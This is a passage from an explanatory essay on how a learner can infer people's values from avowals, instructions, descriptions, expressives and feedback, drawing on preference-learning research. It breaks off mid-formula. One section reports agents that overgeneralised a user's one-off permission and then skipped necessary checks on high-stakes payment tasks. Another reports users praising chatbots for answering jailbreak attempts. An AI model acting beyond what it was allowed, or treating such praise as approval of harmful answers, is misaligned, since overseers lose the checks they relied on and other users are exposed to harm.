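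A learner can accept this and still use the likelihood ratio. If these philosophers are right that avowals are unusually secure, the learner should raise its figure for self-knowledge. Raising it from 80% to 95% in the first calculation, for example, would increase the ratio from 2.8 to 6.1.

Whether "I value honesty" deserves this treatment depends on what the learner is trying to find out. A person can settle whether they endorse honesty by thinking about whether it matters, but this won't settle whether they will tell a buyer next March that their house has damp. Moran's account gives a good reason to take their word on what they endorse. That is mainly what a learner needs when helping someone write down their principles, but a learner predicting their behavior needs more evidence than the avowal. Bar-On's comparison works best for statements that come directly from a feeling, such as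 "I'm so bored of this." A sentence rehearsed for a job interview can have the same grammar without coming from any such state.

### Why not ignore the words and watch the behaviour?

If statements about values are this uncertain, a learner might do better to rely on what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't settle the matter either, once we allow that people make mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which captures what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. Together these produce the policy $\pi$, a complete account of what the person does in every situation:

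$$p(R) = \pi$$

Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly has to work out both $p$ and $R$ from it. The trouble is that every possible reward function fits, given a suitable planner. Take a cashier who always hands back extra change. The cashier may value honesty and act on it sensibly, or may care about nothing and hand back the money by reflex. The cashier may even want to cheat customers and fail every time. To build this last account from the sensible one, define a reversed planner $-p$ that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its opposite. Then

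$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The formula that Jeon and colleagues use for a robot learning from choices has the same ambiguity. The reward appears only multiplied by $\beta$, which measures how reliably the person chooses well. Reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged, so the robot can distinguish someone who usually gets what they want from someone who usually gets the opposite only by assuming that $\beta$ is not negative.

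If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, a learner that prefers simple explanations would tend to favour the absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The cheat who always fails is about as simple as the honest cashier, because two minus signs add very little to a program. The cashier who acts by reflex is about as simple as any explanation can be, because the program needs only the policy and an instruction to follow it whatever the reward. A realistic account would also have to specify the person's biases and their strengths, so Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that its program would be longer.

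Adding speech to the record doesn't remove the problem, because talking is also behaviour. A cashier who loves cheating, fails at it and always misreports their values would also say "I value honesty". To get further, a learner needs assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, which observation alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One example is the 80% figure for self-knowledge in the calculation at the start of this section. If that figure were 20%, with sincerity still at 90%, the same statement would be evidence against valuing honesty.

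People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's values and mistakes. A reasonable starting assumption is that people usually know what they value and usually say so. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply adopting a person's own account, because people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

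### Catching insincere claims about values

Armstrong proposed one way to use such an assumption in a 2018 essay, *Using lying to detect human values*. People who claim values they plainly lack often reveal the lie by hesitating or grimacing. Armstrong thinks this happens because people carry a model of their own values, so those values feel like facts to them, and lying about them triggers the same responses as lying about facts. Developers could therefore train an AI to detect lies about facts, then apply it to a large collection of statements about values. The normative assumption is that lies about values resemble lies about facts.

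A reader of the essay replied that people who claim values they obviously lack are often not lying. In most of the cases this reader had seen, people truly believed that they were kind or loved animals, and overlooked their own behaviour to the contrary. Such people would pass a lie detector test, because it tests only whether they believe what they say. Even a perfect detector could therefore raise the ratio in the first calculation only from 2.8 to 4.

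Armstrong has a possible answer to the objection, because the essay defines a person's values by their own model of them. On that definition, someone who sincerely believes that they love animals does love them, even if they never act on it, so people have much less room to be wrong about their own values. The reader was using "values" to mean something that shows in conduct. The objection succeeds if a value is something a person cares about in a lasting way, since people can be wrong about whether they care.

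### "I value animals"

Another reader of the same essay called "I value animals" pretty worthless and thought "I value animals more than economic growth" would be more informative. Nearly everyone values animals to some extent. A learner also can't tell from "I value animals" what to do when helping animals means giving up something else, which is when the learner most needs to know.

Suppose a supermarket wants to know which customers would pay 10% more for food from farms with better conditions for animals. Perhaps 95% of those who would pay agree with "I value animals", but so do 80% of those who wouldn't, a ratio of about 1.2. If 70% of the first group and 20% of the second say "I'd pay 10% more", the ratio is 3.5. (These figures are also invented.) The second statement names what the speaker would give up, so people who care only a little have less reason to agree with it.

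Some people will say they would give something up to be honest even if they wouldn't, because saying so requires no sacrifice. Research on hypothetical bias also suggests that people often overestimate what they would give. A statement about a past sacrifice avoids part of this problem, since the speaker only has to remember what they did rather than predict what they would do. "I told the buyer about the damp and lost the sale" is better evidence that someone values honesty than "I value honesty", though the speaker could have made that up too.

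## What do instructions and descriptions tell a learner?

The instruction "Take the red one" and the description "Red ones are good" can lead a shopper to buy the same apple, but only the description is much help at the next shop. A shopper who has heard only the instruction doesn't know what to do if that shop has no red apples, or has five kinds. A shopper who has heard the description can make a choice there, but still doesn't know whether a bruised red apple is better than a perfect green one.

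An instruction gives part of a policy (what to do in some situations), while a description gives part of the reward function (what makes an outcome better or worse). A learner that knows the reward function can work out a policy by choosing whatever scores highest. Working out the reward function from a policy is harder, because many reward functions would make the same action the best choice.

### Feedback in a teaching game

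In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied how people teach when they can phrase things however they like. In their online game, 104 pairs, each made up of a learner and a teacher, played ten rounds. The learner had eight seconds per round to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes, without seeing what each shape was worth. The teacher could see the values and sent chat messages after each round. A trained classifier sorted the messages into three forms.

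| Form | Example | What the message is about | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | Everything the robot just collected | 63% |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | The objects in the place named | 6% |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | The feature named | 34% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some teachers used several forms in one round. "Imperative" is a loose label, since it includes "Top left would have been better", which is grammatically an assertion but tells the learner what they should have done. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to evaluations as the learner improved.

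All three forms can feed into one calculation. Software scores how positive or negative a message is, and the learner assumes that this sentiment $\zeta$ depends on the features the message is about:

$$\zeta = \mathbf{f} \cdot \mathbf{w} + \text{noise}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ lists how much the teacher values each feature, and $\mathbf{f}$ shows which features the message concerns and in what proportion. The learner uses linear regression to fit its estimate of $\mathbf{w}$ to the sentiment of the messages.

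The form of a message determines $\mathbf{f}$. Suppose the robot has collected three pink squares and a yellow circle. If the teacher writes "Good job", the learner spreads the credit over everything collected, so its estimate for pink squares rises three times as much as its estimate for yellow circles. The yellow circle gets some credit even if collecting it was a mistake that the teacher chose to overlook. "Yellow is bad" applies only to yellow, whatever the robot has just done.

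Sumers and colleagues then paired 148 new teachers with three artificial learners. The literal learner used only the regression. The pragmatic learner added two assumptions inspired by Grice's maxims. If a message named something without praising or criticising it, such as "pink circles", the learner treated the message as a recommendation. It also lowered its estimates for features the teacher didn't mention. The third learner was a small neural network, trained on the human games to predict the values directly from the words and the robot's actions.

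On average, the literal learner earned 34.7% of the highest possible score, the neural network 35.0% and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, helped by seeing their own scores, which the programs could not see. Adding two rough assumptions about how people talk closed more than four-fifths of the gap between the literal learner and a person. In a separate test on new levels, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2% when it learned only from descriptions, 50.4% from evaluations and 31.7% from imperatives. An imperative concerns one layout of objects, so it helps less on a new level with a different layout.

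### Why would a helpful speaker ever give an instruction?

Descriptions have a cost too, because a general truth may not settle the choice at hand. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues analysed this trade-off with a guide who advises tourists on picking mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of its colour (green 2, red 0, blue −2) and its texture (spotted 1, solid 0, striped −1). The guide sees the first patch a tourist will visit, but not any later ones. If the tourist will visit $H$ patches in all, picking one mushroom from each, the guide values an utterance $u$ at

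$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\, U_{\text{present}}(u) + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\, U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

$U_{\text{present}}$ is the reward the tourist can expect in the visible patch, and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average over all the patches they might meet. The horizon $H$ measures how independently the listener will have to act.

We can apply the study's formulas to a patch of three red mushrooms: one spotted, one solid and one striped. The tourist takes words literally. After an instruction, the tourist picks the named mushroom if it is there and a random one if it isn't. After a description, the tourist favours mushrooms with the better feature but occasionally picks a worse one.

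| Utterance | Reward in this patch | Average reward in a future patch | Value if $H=1$ | Value if $H=2$ | Value if $H=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is worth 1" | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.86 | **0.71** | 0.64 |
| "Green is worth 2" | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.00 | 0.64 | **0.96** |

A guide who will be there for every choice should give an instruction. If the learner will face one more patch alone, the guide should describe a feature that matters both here and elsewhere. If the learner will face three more, the guide should talk about green mushrooms, even though none are in sight. Instructions therefore suit close supervision, and descriptions suit autonomy. Having more options also favors instructions, because an instruction can always single out the best one and a description often can't.

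People broadly followed this pattern. Sumers and colleagues had 99 participants left after excluding those who failed attention or comprehension checks. Each participant advised 28 tourists by choosing from menus of instructions and descriptions. Participants preferred instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting two or four.

### When reading between the lines helps

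A pragmatic listener can learn more from an instruction by asking why the guide gave it. In the patch above, "Take the spotted red one" suggests that spots are better than stripes or a plain surface. It suggests almost nothing about the value of red, because every mushroom there was red.

Sumers and colleagues tested a listener that reasoned in this way and also inferred the guide's horizon from the choice of words. It averaged 0.423 more reward per patch than a literal listener on the 1,203 instructions, but 0.067 less on the 1,569 descriptions. The gain on instructions was this large partly because the test averaged over all possible patches, where a literal reading of an instruction does badly. Obeying the instruction would have worked well in the patch the guide could see.

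The loss on descriptions came from a wrong assumption about the speakers. The model assumes a guide who cares about the tourist's rewards and not about the truth, and who therefore has a reason to exaggerate. By the same formulas, falsely saying "Spotted is worth 2" would bring a literal tourist 0.64 in an average future patch, compared with 0.56 for the true "Spotted is worth 1", because the tourist would choose wrongly less often. A listener who expects such a guide can't rely on the stated number, and still thinks 2 is quite plausible after hearing that spotted is worth 1. The participants nearly always told the truth, so the listener was correcting for exaggeration that rarely occurred.

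A learner has to interpret an instruction before it shows much about what the speaker values, but can mostly just believe an honest description. With speakers who exaggerate, such as people selling mushrooms, a learner who took descriptions literally could easily have done worse.

Obeying instructions too strictly can also lead a learner to worse choices. In 57% of the instructions, the guide named a mushroom that was not the best kind overall, usually because the best kind wasn't in the patch. Sumers and colleagues simulated listeners that went on to learn from their own experience. A literal listener told to take solid green mushrooms had to keep taking them, even after it had worked out that spotted green ones were probably worth more.

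### "The JetBlue flight"

Many utterances are part instruction and part description. The main example in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) is a customer who tells a booking agent "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive. Judging by the flight alone, the customer might like JetBlue or expensive flights. But the customer called it "the JetBlue flight" rather than "the expensive flight", which suggests that the airline mattered more.

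Their model treats the probability of an utterance as a weighted sum of two cases, much like the sum over forces in the early-meetings example:

$$P(u \mid r, \text{options}) = \alpha\, P_{\text{action}}(u \mid r, \text{options}) + (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid r)$$

In the first case, the speaker is only trying to get the right flight now. In the second, the speaker is describing their preferences, $r$, for future use. The weight $\alpha$ represents how "nearsighted" the speaker is. Lin and colleagues set it to 0.5.

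They tested the model on a game in which one player described flights and another tried to book the right ones. After reading the messages, the model had to pick the speaker's best flight from new sets of three. It succeeded 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a version that considered only which flight the speaker meant, 57.8% for one that considered only the words as a description of preferences, and 33% for guessing. Descriptions helped most at the start, but speakers kept mentioning the same few strong preferences, so the flights they asked for became relatively more useful in later rounds.

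A version that was given the better of the two readings for each round reached 62.9%. This was a larger improvement than the 1.3 points gained by mixing the readings instead of relying on descriptions alone. A learner would therefore benefit from working out whether someone who says "I like the cheap JetBlue flight" is stating a general preference or only pointing at a flight.

### What speakers leave out

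The pragmatic learner in the teaching game assumed that unmentioned features were not worth pursuing. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, make the milder assumption that unmentioned features are irrelevant to the choice. They ask people which of two options they prefer, which features of each they prefer, and which features mattered to the decision.

Suppose someone prefers a small green mushroom to a large blue one and says they chose by colour. The program then adds a comparison the person never made, in which a large green mushroom is preferred to a small blue one. If the mushrooms differ in six features and only one matters, swapping the other five in every combination turns one answer into 32 comparisons, counting the original. With simulated answers, the method learned accurate rewards from fewer examples than learning from comparisons alone, and its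 advantage was largest when few features mattered. It also did better with the written descriptions from the flight game, which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features.

Peng and colleagues also tried the method with 36 people. Those who gave descriptions did not report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms, but 12 people in each group may have been too few to detect a moderate difference.

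The flight game shows how the assumption can be wrong. Its speakers tended to mention their most extreme preferences, so a customer who says only "JetBlue" may still want the cheaper of two JetBlue flights. Peng and colleagues limit this error by swapping only values that appear in the pair being compared. They conclude only that size didn't matter to this person between these two mushrooms, not that it never does.

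### Language models and one-off instructions

Later work has adapted the method from these studies to large language models. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to clarify ambiguous instructions and mark the relevant features, then learns a reward function from the instructions and demonstrations. *Where and What* (2026) infers what a shopper wants by having a language model compare the hypotheses that the shopper likes an item and that they dislike it, which is in effect a likelihood ratio.

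Models vary in how well they use a stated preference. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) had models choose among flights and other products with and without the user's own description of what they wanted. The description generally helped a Llama model but made little clear difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), models followed direct statements better than preferences that users implied through their style or comments on past experiences. The drop from direct to implied preferences was steepest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

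Combining evidence over several rounds is a separate skill. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, adapted the flight task so that models saw only a user's choices, with no description. Most models barely improved after the first round. Training them to imitate a program that applies Bayes' theorem worked better than training them on the correct answers. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, found the same for one small model. It matched the ideal recommendation 84% of the time after training to imitate the program and 69% after training on the correct answers.

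How long an instruction applies matters more now that AI agents keep notes about their users between sessions. An agent has to decide whether an instruction covers one task or every task from then on. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) found that recent models tend to assume it covers every task. In their experiments, an agent doing a small chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, asked for confirmation and got a reply like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent then wrote a note for future sessions. Across five Claude models, 69% to 94% of the notes stated a standing rule. Liang and colleagues also judged 93% of 599 notes to be broader in scope than the instruction.

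Later, the agents faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as changes to payments. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without a necessary check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the kind of task.

"You don't need to keep asking me" is vague, and a sensible assistant might apply it to other small chores. Such broad application is harder to justify in a second experiment, where the user said "you should prioritize speed here." Only 32 of 575 notes limited the priority to the task in question, although the user had done so by saying "here."

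Better notes would solve only part of the problem. Agents that received the original conversation instead of a note still took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of cases, so they also overgeneralised the instruction when they read it directly. In the mushroom study's terms, they treated a speaker with a horizon of one as if they had a very long one.

Several systems and tests address scope directly. *MemBubble* (2026) checks whether stored memories overstate what a user said, as when a single request to rewrite code in ANSI C becomes a preference for that language. *TellOnce* (2026) turns corrections to coding agents into rules with a stated scope, which later feedback can revise. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stores each inferred preference with its evidence, its scope and whether it still holds, so an order for oat milk can be labelled "this delivery only". It did better than other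 memory systems on two benchmarks, but Lu and colleagues attribute its advantage in answering questions mainly to learning which records matter for a request, so the result is not clear evidence that scope labels help.

### Speakers with nothing to hide

The speakers in the teaching game, the mushroom study and the flight game had good reasons to be clear and no reason to joke, flatter or pose. Teachers earned a bonus that depended on the learner's score, the mushroom guides were told to be as helpful as possible, and players in the flight game gained points when their partner booked correctly. Lin and colleagues also tested their models on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had understood each other best.

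The experimenters also told the speakers what to prefer. A participant who reads on a screen that green is worth 2 cannot be wrong about whether they like green, so these studies leave out the mistakes people make about their own values, which make a statement like "I value honesty" weaker evidence. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their own preferences about flights and then choose some, which is closer to ordinary life. The choices did not always match the statements, and every model, including the ideal Bayesian one, predicted them much less accurately than the choices of simulated users.

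Even in the teaching game, some messages had little to do with the shapes. A few learners ignored their teachers, and the teachers typed out their frustration. A program that classed such a message as evaluative feedback would lower its estimate of the value of whatever the robot had just collected, even though the teacher was angry about being ignored.

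## What do praise, thanks, complaints and swearing show?

Thanks, praise, complaints and swearing mainly show how the speaker feels, as the angry messages in the teaching game do. They are expressives, and a single word such as "damn" can show a feeling inside an ordinary assertion.

### "Ouch" and "I'm in pain"

A dental patient who says "Ouch!" without feeling pain is insincere, but has not said anything false. If the patient instead says "I just felt a sudden sharp pain," the dentist could reply "That's a lie, I gave you a double dose of Novocain." The same reply to "Ouch!" makes no sense. LibreTexts' *Expressive meaning*, part of a linguistics textbook, takes this example from the linguist Alan Cruse.

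The philosopher David Kaplan explained the difference between "Ouch!" and "I'm in pain" by asking when it is correct to use each expression. A hearer can infer from either one that the speaker is in pain, but Kaplan thought it "simply perverse" to conclude that the two mean the same. Under the rules Reiland gives in *Saying 'Thank You!' and Expressing Gratitude*, it is correct to say "Ouch!" if you are in pain, and "I'm in pain" if you judge that you are.

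The missing judgement matters to a preference learner because a speaker can use an expressive without relying on the kind of belief about themselves that made "I value honesty" weak evidence. If an expressive matches the speaker's feeling 90% of the time, its ratio for that feeling is 9, compared with 2.8 for the statement about honesty.

This makes little difference for pain, since people are rarely wrong about being in pain. They are more often wrong about being annoyed or envious. If someone says "I'm not annoyed, I just want the damn report", the "damn" is probably better evidence of whether they are annoyed than the denial is.

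Some expressives depend on a belief. Kaplan suggested that "Oops!" is correct only if there has been a mishap. A waiter who hears a crash and wrongly thinks they knocked over a glass says "Oops!" sincerely but mistakenly.

### What a swear word adds to a sentence

*The Semantics of Racial Slurs* (Hedger, 2012) uses an example of Kaplan's to separate what a sentence describes from the attitude it displays. We can infer "Kaplan was promoted" from "That damn Kaplan was promoted", but not the reverse. Whether the sentence is true depends only on the promotion. Kaplan judges the display by whether the speaker actually has the attitude.

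The linguist Christopher Potts developed a general theory of such words. In *The expressive dimension* (2007), he argues that they affect the conversation as soon as someone says them. *Expressive meaning*, a handbook chapter on the theory, describes their main properties.

| Property | Example | What a listener can infer |
|---|---|---|
| It belongs to the speaker, even in reported speech | "Sue believes that that bastard Kresge should be fired." | The speaker dislikes Kresge, though Sue may not |
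| It is tied to the moment | "Ouch!" | The speaker hurts now, not last week |
| It survives questions and negation | "Is that bastard Kresge famous?" | The speaker dislikes Kresge, whatever the answer |
| It resists paraphrase | "Oops!" | A mishap, though dictionaries can only describe when people say it |
| It grows with repetition | "Damn, I left my damn keys in the damn car." | More annoyance than one "damn" would show |

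A swear word usually expresses the speaker's own attitude, but it can express someone else's. *Commitments de lingua and assertoric commitments* discusses a father who reports that his son Monty "hates to mow the friggin' lawn." The irritation is most naturally read as Monty's. A learner that reads reported speech therefore has to consider whose attitude the sentence expresses.

The linguist Bart Geurts objected that resistance to paraphrase doesn't distinguish expressives from other words, because "the" and "because" are hard to paraphrase too. Expressives' resistance to paraphrase still causes trouble for a learner that works from summaries or translations. In 1993 the Australian prime minister, Paul Keating, called his Malaysian counterpart "recalcitrant". LibreTexts reports that the Malaysian press translated this as *keras kepala*, literally "hard headed", a phrase suitable for scolding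 a child. The translation kept roughly the same descriptive meaning but added a good deal of contempt, and relations between the countries suffered.

Potts represents an attitude as a triple:

$$\langle a \;\; I \;\; b \rangle, \qquad I \subseteq [-1, 1]$$

Here $a$ is the person with the feeling, $b$ is its target, and $I$ is a range that shows how negative or positive the feeling is and how strong. In an invented example, the range might be the whole of $[-1, 1]$ before a colleague says anything about the printer. "The damn printer's jammed" might narrow it to $[-0.8, 0]$, and two more "damns" to $[-0.8, -0.5]$. Repeating "damn" keeps giving a listener information about how strong the feeling is, unlike repeating "I value honesty", which soon stops helping.

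The target $b$ is harder to identify than the grammar suggests. *A note on interpreting damn expressives* (2014) describes an experiment in which the swear word appeared in different parts of the sentence and participants judged whether the speaker was annoyed with the subject, the object or the whole situation. The word's position did not determine their answer. Someone who says "The damn printer has eaten my thesis" may not usually dislike printers.

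### From a feeling to a value

A feeling is a reaction to an event, and many people with different values react to the same event in the same way. Suppose that the speaker's words depend on a value $v$ only through a feeling $e$. Then

$$P(u \mid v) = \sum_e P(u \mid e)\, P(e \mid v)$$

Imagine that annoyed people swear 30% of the time and other people 1% of the time. Swearing then has a ratio of 30 for annoyance, which is strong evidence. Now suppose that a train is an hour late. Of the passengers who care a lot about punctuality, 95% are annoyed, but so are 80% of the rest. The ratio for caring about punctuality is only

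$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.01}{0.80 \times 0.30 + 0.20 \times 0.01} \approx 1.2$$

No amount of swearing can raise the ratio much further. Even if it proved that the passenger was annoyed, the ratio would be 0.95 divided by 0.80, which is also about 1.2.

The result changes if the same person swears because a meeting starts two minutes late. If that annoys 50% of people who care a lot about punctuality and 2% of others, the ratio is 9.8. An outburst is good evidence of a value when few people without that value would have minded.

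A learner can also wait for more outbursts. Swearing at small delays on five separate days is much better evidence than swearing five times about one delay, because it reflects five separate feelings. A short temper would also explain the pattern, so the learner should check whether the person swears as readily about other things.

The same caution applies to praise. A guest who says "Wow!" at the first mouthful of soup after a long walk is enjoying the soup, but perhaps mostly because they are hungry.

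### Thanks without gratitude

Most thanks are routine. Shoppers thank cashiers whether or not they feel grateful, so "thanks" at a till has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of gratitude. Routine thanks still count as thanks, even when they are insincere. Reiland describes an assistant who hopes for a generous present from her boss, receives the same succulent as everyone else, and says "Thank you!" to avoid giving offence. "Sorry" works similarly when two strangers bump into each other in a doorway.

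Philosophers disagree about what sincere thanks express. Searle says they express gratitude, and Reiland defends this view. Jeremy Schwartz argued in 2020 that "Thank you!" expresses a judgement that gratitude is appropriate. In one of Schwartz's cases, a traveller gets help from a stranger at an airport and is too flustered to feel grateful, but knows that gratitude is due. Schwartz counts the traveller's thanks as sincere. Reiland thinks something has gone slightly wrong, though "insincere" may be too harsh a word.

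If Schwartz is right, a listener can learn something about a speaker's standards from their thanks, and standards usually last longer than a feeling. Reiland replies that on Schwartz's view "Thank you!" would mean the same as "Gratitude is appropriate to you", which it plainly doesn't.

A learner can infer what a person values from thanks that go beyond the routine, even when the person gives no explicit verdict. Someone who says "Thank you for ringing my mother while I was away" is naming something they noticed and appreciated, and would be unlikely to say it if they didn't care whether anyone rang.

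### Venting

Venting is talk that lets out a feeling, whether or not it informs anyone or gets anything done. The simplest cases need no listener. People say "ouch" when they hurt themselves with no one around, and Hedger describes someone who swears and throws a wrench while working on a car. It would be odd to call that swearing a description of the wrench.

Venting in whole sentences is easier to misread, because it can sound like another speech act, such as a report or an announcement. A nurse who comes home from a double shift and says "I hate this job, I'm handing in my notice" seems to be reporting an attitude and announcing a plan, but it would be a mistake to treat this as a decision to resign. The outburst is good evidence of exhaustion and fair evidence that something at work is wrong, but weak evidence about whether the nurse values nursing. Someone who cares a great deal about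 patients may be angrier about a badly run ward than someone who doesn't.

The listener's position helps to distinguish venting from a request for a remedy. If the nurse tells the ward manager that the rota is unsafe, the nurse probably wants a new rota. When saying the same thing to a friend, the nurse may want only sympathy. Time also helps. If the nurse still wants to leave after a week's holiday, that wish is unlikely to be just the effect of one shift.

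The words alone seldom show why someone is swearing. *Filling the emotion gap in linguistic theory*, a commentary on Potts, makes the related criticism that a theory of offensive words needs research on why people curse and how they choose their words.

### Does "stealing is wrong" express a feeling?

Moral expressivists think that a person who calls stealing wrong expresses an attitude towards it, and that this attitude gives the words their meaning. "Stealing is wrong" has the same grammar as "Stealing is common", which is a statement of fact, but expressivists think this similarity is misleading.

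The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* traces the idea to the British philosopher A. J. Ayer, among others. Ayer held that a sentence states something only if it is true or false by definition or if observation could count for or against it. He thought moral claims met neither condition, so he took "Stealing is wrong" to amount to "Stealing!!", with exclamation marks that show a special kind of disapproval.

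The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson started from the view that people use moral language more often to influence others than to inform them. He rejected the simpler idea that "Torture is wrong" reports the speaker's own disapproval. If it did, a person who said it and a person who replied "No, it isn't" would each be describing themselves, so both could be right and they would not be disagreeing.

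Allan Gibbard developed a later version of non-cognitivism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Cognitivism in Ethics* calls norm-expressivism. In his view, someone who calls stealing wrong expresses acceptance of norms, roughly those under which a thief should feel guilty and other people should be angry.

The main rival is cognitivism, which holds that moral statements express beliefs and can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains that non-cognitivists deny that there are moral facts. Error theorists also deny that there are moral facts, but they conclude that moral statements are false.

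Cognitivists often rely on an argument from Peter Geach. Someone can say "If stealing is wrong, then getting your little brother to steal is wrong" without disapproving of stealing. Yet "stealing is wrong" seems to mean the same there as it does on its own, so its meaning can't simply be the speaker's disapproval. Gibbard answers that a moral sentence rules out certain combinations of facts and norms. The sentence about the little brother rules out norms that forbid stealing but allow getting him to steal, and a speaker can rule those out without accepting a norm against stealing.

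A swear word can show annoyance even inside an "if" clause, as "damn" does in "If that damn dog barks again, I'm leaving." A learner can therefore count "damn" as evidence almost wherever it occurs, but should count "wrong" only when the speaker is actually calling something wrong.

If expressivists are right, a sincere "Stealing is wrong" is more direct evidence of what the speaker values than it would be as a claim of fact. Many cognitivists allow that a person could believe stealing is wrong and not care. An expressivist would deny that this person could sincerely call stealing wrong. But the attitude expressed may not last. Ayer describes it as an emotion, which might fade by the evening, while Gibbard describes it as accepting a norm, which is much closer to having a value.

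The dispute over what moral sentences mean should affect the ratios a learner calculates less than its explanations. Which theory of meaning is right doesn't change how often people with different values say "Stealing is wrong". Nearly everyone agrees with that sentence, so its ratio is close to 1 on either theory, whereas "Eating meat is wrong" distinguishes speakers far better.

### Praise and complaint in chat logs

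People also praise chatbots and complain to them, and developers would like to train models on these reactions. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat from people who shared their conversations in return for free access to GPT models. Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first. Feedback was very common in later messages, but praise was rare. They classed most feedback as negative, a category that included rephrasing a request or asking for a missing detail.

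They then used a language model to find feedback in much larger samples. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In the examples the researchers read, users tended to praise a chatbot for answering an improper request instead of refusing. The prompts that led to praise had the lowest average quality in LMSYS, but the highest in WildChat. Many of those in LMSYS were attempts at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and users gave praise to encourage harmful answers.

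When a user says "Great job!" after a harmful answer, the praise is partly a directive, meant to affect what the model does next. It is still good evidence that this user wanted the harmful answer. A developer who took it as a sign of a good answer would train the model to give harmful answers to other people.

Liu and colleagues got mixed results from training on feedback. One method trained a small model, Vicuna, to favour answers that users had praised over answers they had criticised. With LMSYS data, this left Vicuna's score on a test of short questions at 6.09 and lowered its score on longer, harder ones from 26.0 to 21.3. They also had a stronger model rewrite criticised WildChat answers to address the users' complaints, then trained Vicuna on the rewrites. Vicuna scored 6.86 on the short questions, compared with 6.38 when it was trained on answers the stronger model had written without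 seeing the complaints. On the harder questions, it scored 23.4 instead of 28.0. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder requests were already clear, so training a model to guess at unspoken wishes may have made it follow those requests less closely.

Poor detection may also have hurt the results. In the fully labelled conversations, the language model found only 36% of the feedback that the researchers had marked.

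Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that complaints are a strong signal that the usual tests miss. They had a large model and a small model revise answers from 1,000 real cases, with and without the user's complaint. Another model checked whether each revision dealt with the complaint. Including the complaint raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

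An automatic judge then compared the revisions without seeing the complaint. In cases where, according to the earlier check, only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Liu and colleagues had also relied on automatic scoring, so they may have underestimated what complaints can do.

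In a separate test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers. Telling the small model only that something was wrong, as a bare complaint does, raised its repair rate from 49% to 60%.

The result for real conversations is less secure than the percentages suggest. On those conversations, the automatic check agreed only modestly with a human annotator, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). The check also tested whether a revision did what the user asked for in the complaint, which is easier for a model that has read the complaint. And the models only revised answers, so the experiment doesn't show that training models on complaints would improve them.

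Both studies concern feedback on answers, and inferring a user's values from that feedback is a further step. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed praise from their real conversations, along with complaints that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question. The second filter alone removed just over half of the feedback it was applied to. Their example is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Leaving out the vegan request makes sense when training a model for everyone, but a system meant to learn what this user cares about should keep it. The user may be vegan, or may have a vegan guest coming to dinner. A request for a vegan packed lunch a month later would make the guest a less likely explanation.

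## How can an attitude be recovered from irony, exaggeration and jokes?

A customer who says "I paid a million dollars for this coffee" shows annoyance about as clearly as one who says "this damn coffee". But the first remark contains no word that expresses feeling, so a listener has to infer the annoyance from a false statement about the price.

The basic rational speech act model can't recover an attitude from irony, exaggeration or jokes, because it assumes that speakers never say anything literally false. If a speaker said that a coffee cost a million dollars, the model's listener would conclude that it really did.

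### The million-dollar coffee

Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, repaired the model by giving the speaker a choice of topic. The speaker may want to convey the price, their feeling about the price, or both, and doesn't mind what the literal listener concludes about anything else. Let $s$ be the price, $a$ the feeling and $g$ the topic, so that $g(s,a)$ is the part the speaker wants to get across. Then

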